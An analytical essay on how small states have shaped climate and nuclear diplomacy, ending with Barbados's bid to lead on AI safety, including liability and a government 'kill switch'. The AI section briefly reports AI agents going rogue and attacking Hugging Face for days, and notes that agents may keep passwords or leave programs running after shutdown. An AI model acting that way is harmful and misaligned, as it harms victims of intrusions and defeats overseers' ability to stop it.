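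Betzold's *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations* (2010) argues that weak parties can influence a negotiation by drawing on outside sources of power, and uses this idea to explain how the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) shaped climate talks between 1990 and 1997. A foreign scientist who works out how a proposal would affect Tuvalu lends the country expertise, and a German campaign group that embarrasses its own government lends it political pressure. The scientist and the campaign group can also withdraw their help.

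In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's, even if no one sympathizes with Tuvalu or helps it. Countries never agreed on voting rules for UN climate conferences, which decide by consensus, so a large group of states has influence there mainly because it is awkward to overrule.

Águeda Corneloup and Mol (2014), in *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations*, examined how small island states used moral claims in the talks leading to the 2009 Copenhagen summit. These states wanted a 1.5 °C limit on warming above pre-industrial levels, funding to adapt to climate change, and a legally binding agreement. The study finds that they got a surprisingly large part of this, given their limited material power. That seems generous, because although the Copenhagen Accord promised funding, it adopted a 2 °C goal, left 1.5 °C for a later review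 and was not legally binding.

The islands relied on more than moral claims. Gurresø's *Understanding the Power Resources of Small Island States* summarises the same theory and describes three other kinds of leadership: intellectual, which relies on science; environmental, which means setting an example at home; and entrepreneurial, which means drafting deals that others can accept. At the 2019 climate conference in Madrid, Gurresø watched island negotiators write compromise proposals to end a stalemate between rich countries and the G77.

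### The island alliance and the 1.5 °C goal

In November 1989 the Maldives hosted a conference of small states on rising seas. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) formed the following year and now has 44 members and observers, about a fifth of the UN's membership. The islands have about 65 million people, less than 1% of the world's population, though *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017) puts their share at about 5%.

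The alliance's early demands mostly failed. In 1991 it proposed that industrialised countries pay for the "loss and damage" that rising seas would cause, but industrialised countries immediately rejected the idea. In 1994 it proposed a draft protocol, written by Nauru, that would have required rich countries to cut emissions by 20% by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required much smaller cuts.

European Union ministers adopted a 2 °C limit on warming in 1996. In 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) commissioned research from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. The research found that 2 °C would be devastating for small islands. At that year's climate conference, the alliance began to demand a 1.5 °C limit under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Common Dreams (2015) reports that the slogan rallied more than 100 countries and united the islands with the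 African bloc. Archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote that a goal of about 2 °C would "condemn Africa to incineration".

Germany paid for much of the scientific help. The International Climate Initiative's *Survive* records €7.5 million from the German government between 2011 and 2016 for advice to small islands and the least developed countries. The Potsdam Institute ran the project, which produced more than 350 documents and advised delegates at more than 190 negotiating sessions and strategy meetings. The Initiative had already spent €2 million on similar support from late 2008. Combined spending averaged about €1.2 million a year, a small amount for a government programme, though it would have been a large expense for Tuvalu.

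Benjamin and Thomas (2016), in *1.5 To Stay Alive*, attribute the islands' eventual success mainly to the Structured Expert Dialogue, part of the review promised in Copenhagen. Scientists and governments discussed the evidence between 2013 and 2015, and the resulting report concluded that 2 °C was not a safe limit. Island and least developed countries had been putting 1.5 °C into the draft agreement since 2011.

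Climate Analytics' *Turning up the heat* (2015) reports that 114 governments had backed the lower limit of 1.5 °C by the halfway point of the Paris conference in December 2015, despite objections from Saudi Arabia in particular. Its author was advising St Lucia, so he had a reason to stress the islands' role, but he also credits the French hosts, who realised they couldn't get an agreement without some reference to 1.5 °C.

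The Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. It has a separate article on loss and damage, but the accompanying decision rules out using that article as a basis for liability or compensation. Small island states also secured special recognition of their circumstances. Ourbak and Magnan report that they resisted requests for the same recognition from other groups of developing countries, mainly to protect their own preferential access to climate finance.

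It is harder to credit the islands with changing how countries behave. Fossil-fuel emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015. The year 2024 was also the first in which the average global temperature exceeded 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, though Climate Analytics (2025) points out that the limit refers to averages over 20 to 30 years.

Governments' climate plans have improved somewhat. Climate Analytics estimated in 2015 that the first national pledges would lead to warming of around 3 °C. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme put the figure at 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments carried out their pledges in full. Cheap solar power probably explains much of the improvement, but the 1.5 °C goal helped too. The Paris conference asked for a scientific report on the goal, which was published in 2018 and showed that meeting the goal would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around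 2050. Many governments have since adopted that date as a target, though meeting it will be much harder than adopting it.

Countries agreed in 2022 to set up a loss-and-damage fund, 31 years after the original proposal. By the end of 2025, donors had pledged less than $1 billion to it.

### Vanuatu's request to the World Court

In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Port Vila, Vanuatu, began asking Pacific governments to take climate change to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Vanuatu's government adopted the idea in 2021. A state normally needs another state's consent to sue it there, but the General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the consent of the states that the opinion might embarrass.

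Blue Ocean Law, a firm in Guam, led Vanuatu's legal team, and 18 countries, including Bangladesh, Sierra Leone, Germany and New Zealand, worked on the request. They wanted the Court to say what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gases, and what the legal consequences are for a state that causes significant harm by failing to do it. The UN pays the Court's costs, so Vanuatu's main expenses were lawyers and diplomacy. The share of these expenses that foreign donors covered is harder to establish than it is for AOSIS.

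The Assembly sent the request in March 2023, adopting the text by consensus with more than 130 sponsors, although PINA's *UN General Assembly votes to seek world court’s opinion* (2023) describes this as a vote. In July 2025 the judges held unanimously that states must prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state in breach may owe reparation. They also treated 1.5 °C as the main temperature goal that the parties to the Paris Agreement had agreed on, which gave the islands' wording from 2015 more legal weight.

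Vanuatu then asked the Assembly to endorse the opinion. Its February draft sought full compensation, according to the headline of PINA's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN* reports that the Trump administration urged other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution. Vanuatu persisted, and in May 2026, after several proposed amendments, the Assembly adopted a text by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions.

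Support was less complete when governments endorsed legal duties than when they had asked about them. allAfrica (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Four of these eight states were G77 members. India and Nigeria abstained. Down To Earth's *US opposes, India and 27 nations abstain* reports that many countries worried about disrupting the Paris Agreement, and that emerging economies were concerned about the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

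The opinion has affected courts more than governments. Down To Earth quotes a policy adviser who found that it had influenced at least two national and regional judgments within six months. At the climate talks in Belém in November 2025, however, Saudi Arabia called any mention of it in the final texts a "red, red line", and The Indian Express reports that the opinion had little impact there. No large emitter appears to have cut its emissions because of the opinion yet, though such a cut would be surprising so soon.

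### The Marshall Islands against nine nuclear powers

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. The largest, in March 1954, spread fallout over inhabited atolls. Tony de Brum saw the flash as a boy from an island hundreds of kilometres away. He was foreign minister when the Marshall Islands took the nuclear powers to court in 2014.

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. It asked the Court to declare that they had broken their duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to order them to begin complying within a year, but it did not ask for money. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out this duty for its members, and the Marshall Islands argued that customary law placed the same duty on the nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

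The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a campaign group in California, supported the cases. A Dutch lawyer helped to lead them, and the legal team reportedly worked for free. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The cases against the other six states never began because those states didn't consent. A separate lawsuit against the United States in an American court also failed.

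The Court dismissed the three remaining cases in October 2016 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. The majority held that there had been no dispute when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because it hadn't first made clear to the three governments that it thought they were violating their obligations. The Marshall Islands had criticised nuclear-armed states in general at a conference in Mexico two months before filing, but Britain wasn't there. The judges split 9–7 in the Indian and Pakistani cases and 8–8 in the British one, which the Court's president decided with his casting vote.

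The judgment acknowledged that the suffering caused by the tests gave the Marshall Islands special reasons for concern about disarmament, but held that the country still had to show that the Court had jurisdiction. Its moral leadership might have had more influence at a conference. If it had written to the British government before filing, its case against Britain might have survived this objection to jurisdiction, though Britain had raised others.

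The cases against Britain, India and Pakistan produced no agreed text, and from the Marshall Islands' point of view the three governments' conduct got worse. In 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction so that similar cases would be hard to bring. In 2021 it raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, although it had previously planned to reduce the stockpile to 180. India's and Pakistan's arsenals have also grown, but they very probably would have anyway, since each country is mainly responding to its neighbours.

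### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Campaigners for a nuclear ban held the decisive vote without the nuclear powers. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. Survivors and doctors there described burns, radiation sickness and hospitals that could not cope. This moved the discussion from deterrence, on which the nuclear powers could claim expertise, to injuries that any health minister could understand.

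In 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led a UN General Assembly resolution to start negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat, presided over the talks in New York and prepared the draft treaty. Pacific states had a strong claim to speak there because Britain and the United States had tested nuclear weapons on islands that now belong to Kiribati, and Fijian soldiers had served at the British tests.

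The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, lobbied governments and gave them arguments and legal advice. Norway's government helped fund its early work. After a change of government, Norway voted against starting treaty negotiations and did not attend them, so the campaign lost one of its most useful backers before the treaty existed.

The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies boycotted the talks. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore, an AOSIS member, abstaining. Either country could have blocked the treaty under consensus rules.

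The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* describes a comprehensive ban on developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Members must also assist victims and clean up contaminated land under their own jurisdiction. Kiribati must therefore assist people harmed by British and American tests. The treaty also makes states that tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping, but only if they join.

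The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) lists 75 parties and 26 further signatories, up from 73 parties in February 2025. At least 21 of the 122 governments that voted for the treaty have therefore neither signed nor joined it. Ratification takes parliamentary time, and some of these countries depend on a nuclear power for aid or defence.

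No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. dpa-AFX's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026) reports that the number of warheads is rising for the first time in decades. ICAN argues that the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did with landmines. That would take much longer than five years, and there is little evidence for it so far.

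### Why some attempts failed

Four conditions seem to have helped small states: visible victims, a group of states that negotiated together, legal and scientific help, and a forum where small states had equal standing. Copenhagen and Palau's court campaign are two failures worth considering alongside the four cases. Palau, a Pacific island state, tried in 2011 and 2012 to get a climate opinion from the International Court of Justice. It had help from Yale University but dropped the plan before a vote, reportedly under American pressure.

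| Attempt | Group of states | Forum | Agreed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | AOSIS and allies | Final deal among about two dozen leaders | A 2 °C goal |
| Palau's court request, 2011–12 | No broad sponsoring group | General Assembly | None |
| Marshall Islands' cases, 2014–16 | None; it sued alone | Court needing the defendants' consent | None |
| Paris, 2015 | AOSIS and more than 100 allies | Consensus of all parties | 1.5 °C in the treaty |
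| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Broad majority with six main sponsors | Conference with majority voting | A complete ban, for members |
| Vanuatu's court request, 2021–25 | 18 states, then more than 130 sponsors | General Assembly | A unanimous opinion |

All six attempts had visible victims and expert help, so these can't explain why some failed, although they may still have been necessary. Only the successes had both a large group and a suitable forum. Copenhagen had the group, but a small number of leaders wrote the final deal in private. Several countries, including Tuvalu, objected, and the conference only "took note" of the deal. Palau had the right forum but few committed partners, and it relied on American money under a treaty of association. The Marshall Islands had neither a group nor a suitable forum.

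Six attempts are too few to prove much, and they happened at different times. Vanuatu could point to the Paris Agreement and another ten years of storms, which Palau could not. AOSIS members are also not fully united. Trinidad and Tobago, one of the countries that inspired the alliance, exports natural gas and was one of only two members that had not ratified the Paris Agreement by September 2017.

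A campaign on shipping gives more reason for caution about equal votes, because small states are easier to threaten. The Marshall Islands pushed the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates ships, to limit emissions, and in 2018 the organization set a goal of halving them by 2050. Corbett and his co-authors attribute the country's influence to its vision, the expertise it built and its success in finding allies. But in October 2025 the members voted 57–49 to postpone a charge on ships' emissions for a year, after the United States threatened supporters with sanctions and port fees.

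None of the four conditions gives small states control over coal plants or missiles. Fiji was the first country to ratify the Paris Agreement, and other islands quickly followed. But to take effect, the agreement needed ratification by 55 parties that together produced 55% of global emissions. The islands could help reach the required number of parties, but they produced almost none of the emissions.

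### Whether small states front for others

Critics say that small states sometimes act as the sympathetic public face of campaigns that Northern organisations designed. The evidence for this varies widely between cases.

In *AOSIS Chairmanship* (2026), the Maldives Mission claims that the Maldives founded AOSIS with Trinidad and Tobago and Vanuatu. The first chair, Van Lierop, likewise credits the Maldives' president and Trinidad and Tobago's environment minister with inspiring the alliance, and says campaign groups were drawn to it and encouraged to support it. The Maldives and Van Lierop both have reasons to credit governments. The British lawyer James Cameron, who represented AOSIS in the talks, calls it "a coalition I helped to build".

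Foreign help came early. Australia paid part of the cost of the 1989 conference in the Maldives. In September 1991 the John Merck Fund, an American foundation, gave Cameron's organisation a grant for legal advice to small islands during the talks, according to the fund's entry for the *Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development* (1991). IIED's *Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development* adds that the organisation advised AOSIS for many years. The islands had held their conference and formed their alliance before that grant, which suggests that the money supported an existing project, but the timing doesn't show who first suggested each proposal.

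Van Lierop was an American civil rights lawyer. *The Carbon Brief Interview* (Gabbatiss, 2023) reports that Vanuatu's leaders recruited him to represent the country at the UN about ten years before the climate talks began. Van Lierop says his proposal on loss and damage came partly from his work in American civil rights cases. Ian Fry, the Tuvalu negotiator who told delegates in Copenhagen that the fate of "my country" was in their hands, was an Australian who lived near Canberra.

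Neither Van Lierop nor Fry shared the islanders' circumstances, so they were poor descriptive representatives. But unlike a self-appointed NGO, they had authority from governments that could replace them. Van Lierop's part in the talks ended in 1994, sooner than he wanted. Tuvalu still employed Fry at the Paris talks, six years after Copenhagen.

Germany's funding is also weak evidence that the islands were acting as a front for it. The European Union, including Germany, had favoured a 2 °C limit since 1996, and the islands used German-funded science to argue for a stricter one. Germany would be unlikely to have paid for that science if it had wanted the islands to promote its own position.

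Vanuatu's climate court campaign is the clearest case of local initiative, since Pacific students began it and a Pacific government took it up. The nuclear ban had both Southern and Western origins. Ronald McCoy, a Malaysian doctor, proposed ICAN in 2005, and an Australian doctors' group helped set it up in Melbourne. Costa Rica had circulated a model treaty at the UN in 1997, but lawyers and scientists from mostly Western campaign groups had written it.

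The charge is strongest against the Marshall Islands' cases. The Californian foundation had campaigned for disarmament for decades and had given de Brum an award in 2012. In the cases, the country asked for what the foundation wanted and sought nothing for people who still live with the effects of the tests. De Brum had personal reasons to want disarmament, so he and the foundation may simply have agreed. But Marshallese families waiting for compensation might reasonably have preferred a lawsuit that sought it.

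The Marshall Islands voted for the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 but had not signed it by 2025, despite ICAN's appeals. One of its objections was that the treaty could make it responsible for helping the victims of American nuclear tests.

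## Whether small states can lead on AI

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no company that builds frontier AI, but its prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with António Guterres on 23 November 2026. She spoke mainly as a customer for AI, which gave her less moral authority than an islander speaking about the flooding of their home, but perhaps more bargaining power.

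### The Bridgetown summit

The UN's advance estimates of attendance at the Bridgetown summit ranged from about 150 people to more than 250. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) lists ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts among those expected. The UAE sent a minister, and the UN's Scientific Panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM. Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video.

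The organisers left out military uses of AI, though Guterres repeated there that he wants a ban on autonomous weapons. The omission may have made it easier for the United States and China to send representatives. It also excluded the AI subject on which Caribbean governments had a detailed common position, set out in the CARICOM declaration of 2023.

The summit produced the "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. The hosts also asked UN members to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to the UN News Service story on allAfrica, this would cover:

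- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that can't do these things alone

Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety arrangements. Guterres spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology in his opening speech (WAM, 2026). If that worked, an official in Bridgetown could read a test report from Singapore and know what the testers had checked. But such a framework wouldn't oblige a laboratory to submit its model for testing, which is hard to reconcile with the "independent and credible oversight" that Guterres wants.

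The UN had planned no negotiated outcome, so no text bound governments. Berliner Zeitung describes the result as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. No government appears to have announced since then that it has joined. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish Call, but Finland helped launch it.

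Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He plans to recommend the framework to his successor, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. A new secretary-general may have other priorities, so Barbados would be safer putting a resolution to the General Assembly.

### Making laboratories pay

Mottley's complaint that small states lack a say in rules that affect them is partly about who can build AI. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports that she wants immediate investment in local infrastructure, varied datasets and training, and that she warned against letting a few companies profit from personal data.

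Mottley made her two most specific demands in response to an question at a public conversation with Guterres. The questioner asked whether a frontier laboratory should pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados needed a "kill switch" that could block the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, according to allAfrica.

A government contract would do little to make the laboratory pay. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous year, and the hacked bank wouldn't be a party to the government's contract anyway. Barbados would need a law that makes developers liable for damage their agents do there, and a way to collect. A court in Bridgetown could award damages, but if the laboratory had no assets in Barbados, the bank would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the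 judgment.

Oil shipping has a partial solution to this problem. Under a 1992 convention, the owner of a tanker that spills oil is liable up to a limit, usually without anyone having to prove fault. Owners of larger tankers must carry insurance, and member states check for it when ships use their ports. Barbados could require similar insurance from companies that want to sell AI there. That would help only if the agent came from one of those companies. Insurers might also refuse to cover an accident that could hit thousands of banks at once.

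### What an off-switch would require

Mottley said it must be "a condition of the sale" that the buyer can say "that's it. No more." Most government users would reach a frontier model over the internet, with the model running on the supplier's servers. Barbados could stop its own use by cancelling the digital keys that give its ministries access, or by blocking the connection where government traffic leaves the country's network, but the model would keep working for everyone else.

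To cut off a model in an emergency, officials would first need a list of every system that depends on it. This list would be hard to compile because software sellers often build other companies' models into their products. If the model runs as an agent, it may also hold passwords to government databases or have started programs on other machines that can keep running after the model is gone. Officials would have to cancel those passwords and find those programs too.

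Staff would also need a way to work without the system, and practice in doing so. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A hospital that relied on AI to schedule operations could be disrupted in a similar way if the government turned the AI off without warning. If Barbados ran a downloaded model on its own machines, switching it off would be simpler, provided officials knew where all the copies were.

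The contract would need to let the government suspend the service at once, without giving a reason or paying a penalty. The supplier and any reseller would have to cut access within a stated number of minutes, confirm that they had done so, and hand over the records that investigators need. These requirements are technically ordinary, but a very small customer would have difficulty securing them because the supplier can insist on its standard terms.

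A more serious limit is that a buyer's switch can't stop an agent running in another country from attacking a Barbadian bank, which is the accident Mottley was asked about. Only the people running that agent, or the companies whose computers it uses, could stop it. So Barbados would also need suppliers to promise to stop any of their agents that attack Barbadian systems, and to keep a contact on duty day and night.

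Other proposals would give different parties the power to shut down AI systems. Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that American lawmakers want their government to be able to order dangerous AI tools turned off. Washington could do that by law because the main companies are in its jurisdiction. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, calls for mechanisms that let "human operators" shut down powerful systems, though the operator of a model on a laboratory's servers may well be the laboratory itself.

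### Testing the parallel with nuclear weapons and climate

Small states made the most progress on climate and nuclear weapons when victims were visible, responsibility was clear, and they had a shared negotiating group, equal votes and independent science. AI resembles those cases in some of these respects but not others.

Harm from AI is harder to photograph than a flooded village or a radiation burn. The Barbadian bank was hypothetical, and the known victims of stray AI agents are mostly in larger countries. Intrusions are also easy to miss. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face continued for days before the company raised the alarm. Small states could make a stronger case if their banks and hospitals published their losses from AI-assisted attacks.

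Responsibility can be clearer for AI harms than for climate harms. Barbados produces less than 0.01% of the world's greenhouse gases, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Blueprints for a Greener Tomorrow* notes, but it can't trace a particular storm to a particular country's emissions. The Hugging Face attack had an identifiable victim and developer. But if criminals used the model, the developer could blame them, and it may hold the best evidence of what happened. A duty to report incidents and preserve records would help small states more than another statement that companies are responsible.

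Small states have a much weaker negotiating group on AI than on climate. Before the 2026 climate conference, Uruguay could speak for the G77 and China together. On frontier AI, China is one of the two countries whose laboratories others want to restrain, and Singapore and the UAE have AI industries to protect. The Forum of Small States, an informal UN group with 108 members, is a possible alternative. Singapore and Rwanda used it in 2024 to publish a guide to AI policy for small states, but agreeing on demands is much harder than sharing advice. There is also little sign of a Caribbean position on frontier models. The priorities CPA UK published from a workshop with delegates from Barbados, Belize, Saint Lucia and several territories included training parliamentarians and supervising AI in parliaments.

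Small states have equal votes in the UN General Assembly but have not used them to start talks on the framework. CARICOM's 14 UN members have 14 votes there, while the United States and China have two between them. There was no proposal to vote on at the Bridgetown summit. A majority in the Assembly could launch talks even if the United States and China objected, but it couldn't make either of them test a model. The nuclear ban treaty has likewise been unable to compel nuclear-armed states.

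**Independent science** exists in part, since the Scientific Panel can review published evidence. But the island alliance could commission a German institute to study what 2 °C of warming would do, and the institute had the data it needed. Nobody can study an unreleased model in the same way unless the laboratory allows it. Barbados could still pay for tests of models already on sale, for example to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Bajan, the local creole. The Panel's paper on capacity-building supports such testing, which would cost far less than building a model.

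### The gap in incident response teams

Poor countries' lack of cyber defences is probably the best available evidence that AI accidents would hurt them more. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Gill, who cites the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*.

The count of six teams in low-income countries is probably incomplete. Burkina Faso, Malawi, Rwanda, Togo and Uganda all have national teams, which would leave only one for the other twenty or so low-income countries. The figures may cover only members of an international association, which many company and university teams in rich countries could join. The gap would still be large, since high-income countries have roughly twice the population of low-income ones but, on these figures, more than 80 times as many teams.

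The figures are much weaker evidence about small islands. The World Bank classifies Barbados as high-income, so any Barbadian team would be among the 500, and almost no small island developing state is in the low-income group. A small island may well be vulnerable for other reasons, such as having two or three main banks and few security specialists, but Mottley would need different figures to show that.

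### Customers, future harms and private companies

Small states want AI in a way that they never wanted nuclear weapons. Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants at her summit proposed regional pools of AI chips. This demand weakens any threat by small states to refuse AI. Climate diplomacy is a closer comparison than nuclear diplomacy, since islands that asked for lower emissions also burned imported diesel to make electricity. They could consistently want the energy and object to the damage, and Barbados can do the same with AI.

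The extreme harms the Calls describe have not happened, whereas nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before diplomats began negotiating over them. Small states have occasionally led before any disaster occurred. In 1967 Malta, which then had about as many people as Barbados has now, asked the General Assembly to treat the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind" before anyone was mining it commercially. The idea became part of the 1982 law of the sea convention, which created an authority in Jamaica to license mining and share the proceeds.

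Malta's success was incomplete, for reasons that would also apply to AI. Rich countries refused to join the convention until a 1994 agreement weakened its rules on technology transfer and production limits. The United States never joined, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the international seabed without going through the International Seabed Authority.

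A few companies make many of the decisions about AI that governments make about nuclear weapons. Eleven days after the Bridgetown summit, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed ten principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit focused on British-American relations, drafted the principles after King Charles invited people to a meeting in Scotland, and the firms could sign them without the agreement of any small state.

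However, companies can be easier to influence than governments. OpenAI changed its rules on warning victims after public criticism, without waiting for a treaty, and a company's new policy can apply in every country where it operates. Mottley seems to have less faith in voluntary changes, since she said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate can rein in the concentration of power.

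### Bargaining with markets and minerals

In its 2026 report *The Essential Convergence*, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposed instead that governments bargain with access to their markets and minerals. A government that can deny a company customers or raw materials has leverage even if the company is unsympathetic.

Large markets do have this kind of power. Brazil's supreme court blocked Elon Musk's social network X in August 2024 after it defied court orders. X came back online in October after paying its fines and appointing a legal representative. But a company can decide that a market isn't worth the trouble. When Canada required platforms to pay for news in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. Canada has about 40 million people, while CARICOM's members have fewer than 20 million between them, most of them in Haiti. An AI company would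 lose little business by leaving the Caribbean.

Barbados could use the leverage of a larger market by supporting Macron's proposal to make the Paris principles a condition of market access. If the European Union adopted that condition, companies would have a strong reason to comply. But Barbados would then be enforcing terms that others had written, unless it obtained something in return for its support, such as a duty to warn the victims of stray AI agents.

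Minerals are a less promising source of power for small states, because few of them have any that AI companies need. Jamaica mines bauxite, from which refiners can extract gallium, a metal used in some chips. Most islands have nothing comparable. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is much better placed, because it mines about 70% of the world's cobalt. When it suspended exports in 2025 and then imposed quotas, the price more than doubled. But batteries use far more cobalt than chips do, so carmakers would suffer before AI laboratories did. Chip manufacturers also need some metals in such small quantities that they could stockpile them.

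China provides the best evidence that minerals can change American policy. In October 2025 it threatened much wider controls on rare earth exports, and within weeks Washington agreed to concessions on tariffs and technology exports. But China dominates both the mining and refining of rare earths, and neither Congo nor Jamaica dominates both stages for its own minerals.

Earlier attempts by mineral producers to act together are discouraging. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) formed a group of copper exporters in 1967. They cut exports during the slump of 1974 and 1975 but couldn't stop the price from falling, partly because other producers didn't join in. Mineral exporters also have reasons to make separate deals. Congo signed a minerals partnership with the United States in December 2025, alongside a peace agreement with Rwanda, and it would risk losing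 American help with a war if it used those minerals to demand limits on AI.

Joint buying seems a more realistic way for small states to bargain. Eastern Caribbean states have bought medicines together since 1986, and countries across the Americas have bought vaccines through a regional fund since the late 1970s. Caribbean governments could similarly negotiate one AI contract with an off-switch, an insurance requirement and a deadline for reporting incidents. A supplier might accept these terms for fifteen governments after refusing them for one, especially if a competitor had already agreed. The contract would protect the buyers from some accidents but wouldn't give them a say over what the laboratory trained next.
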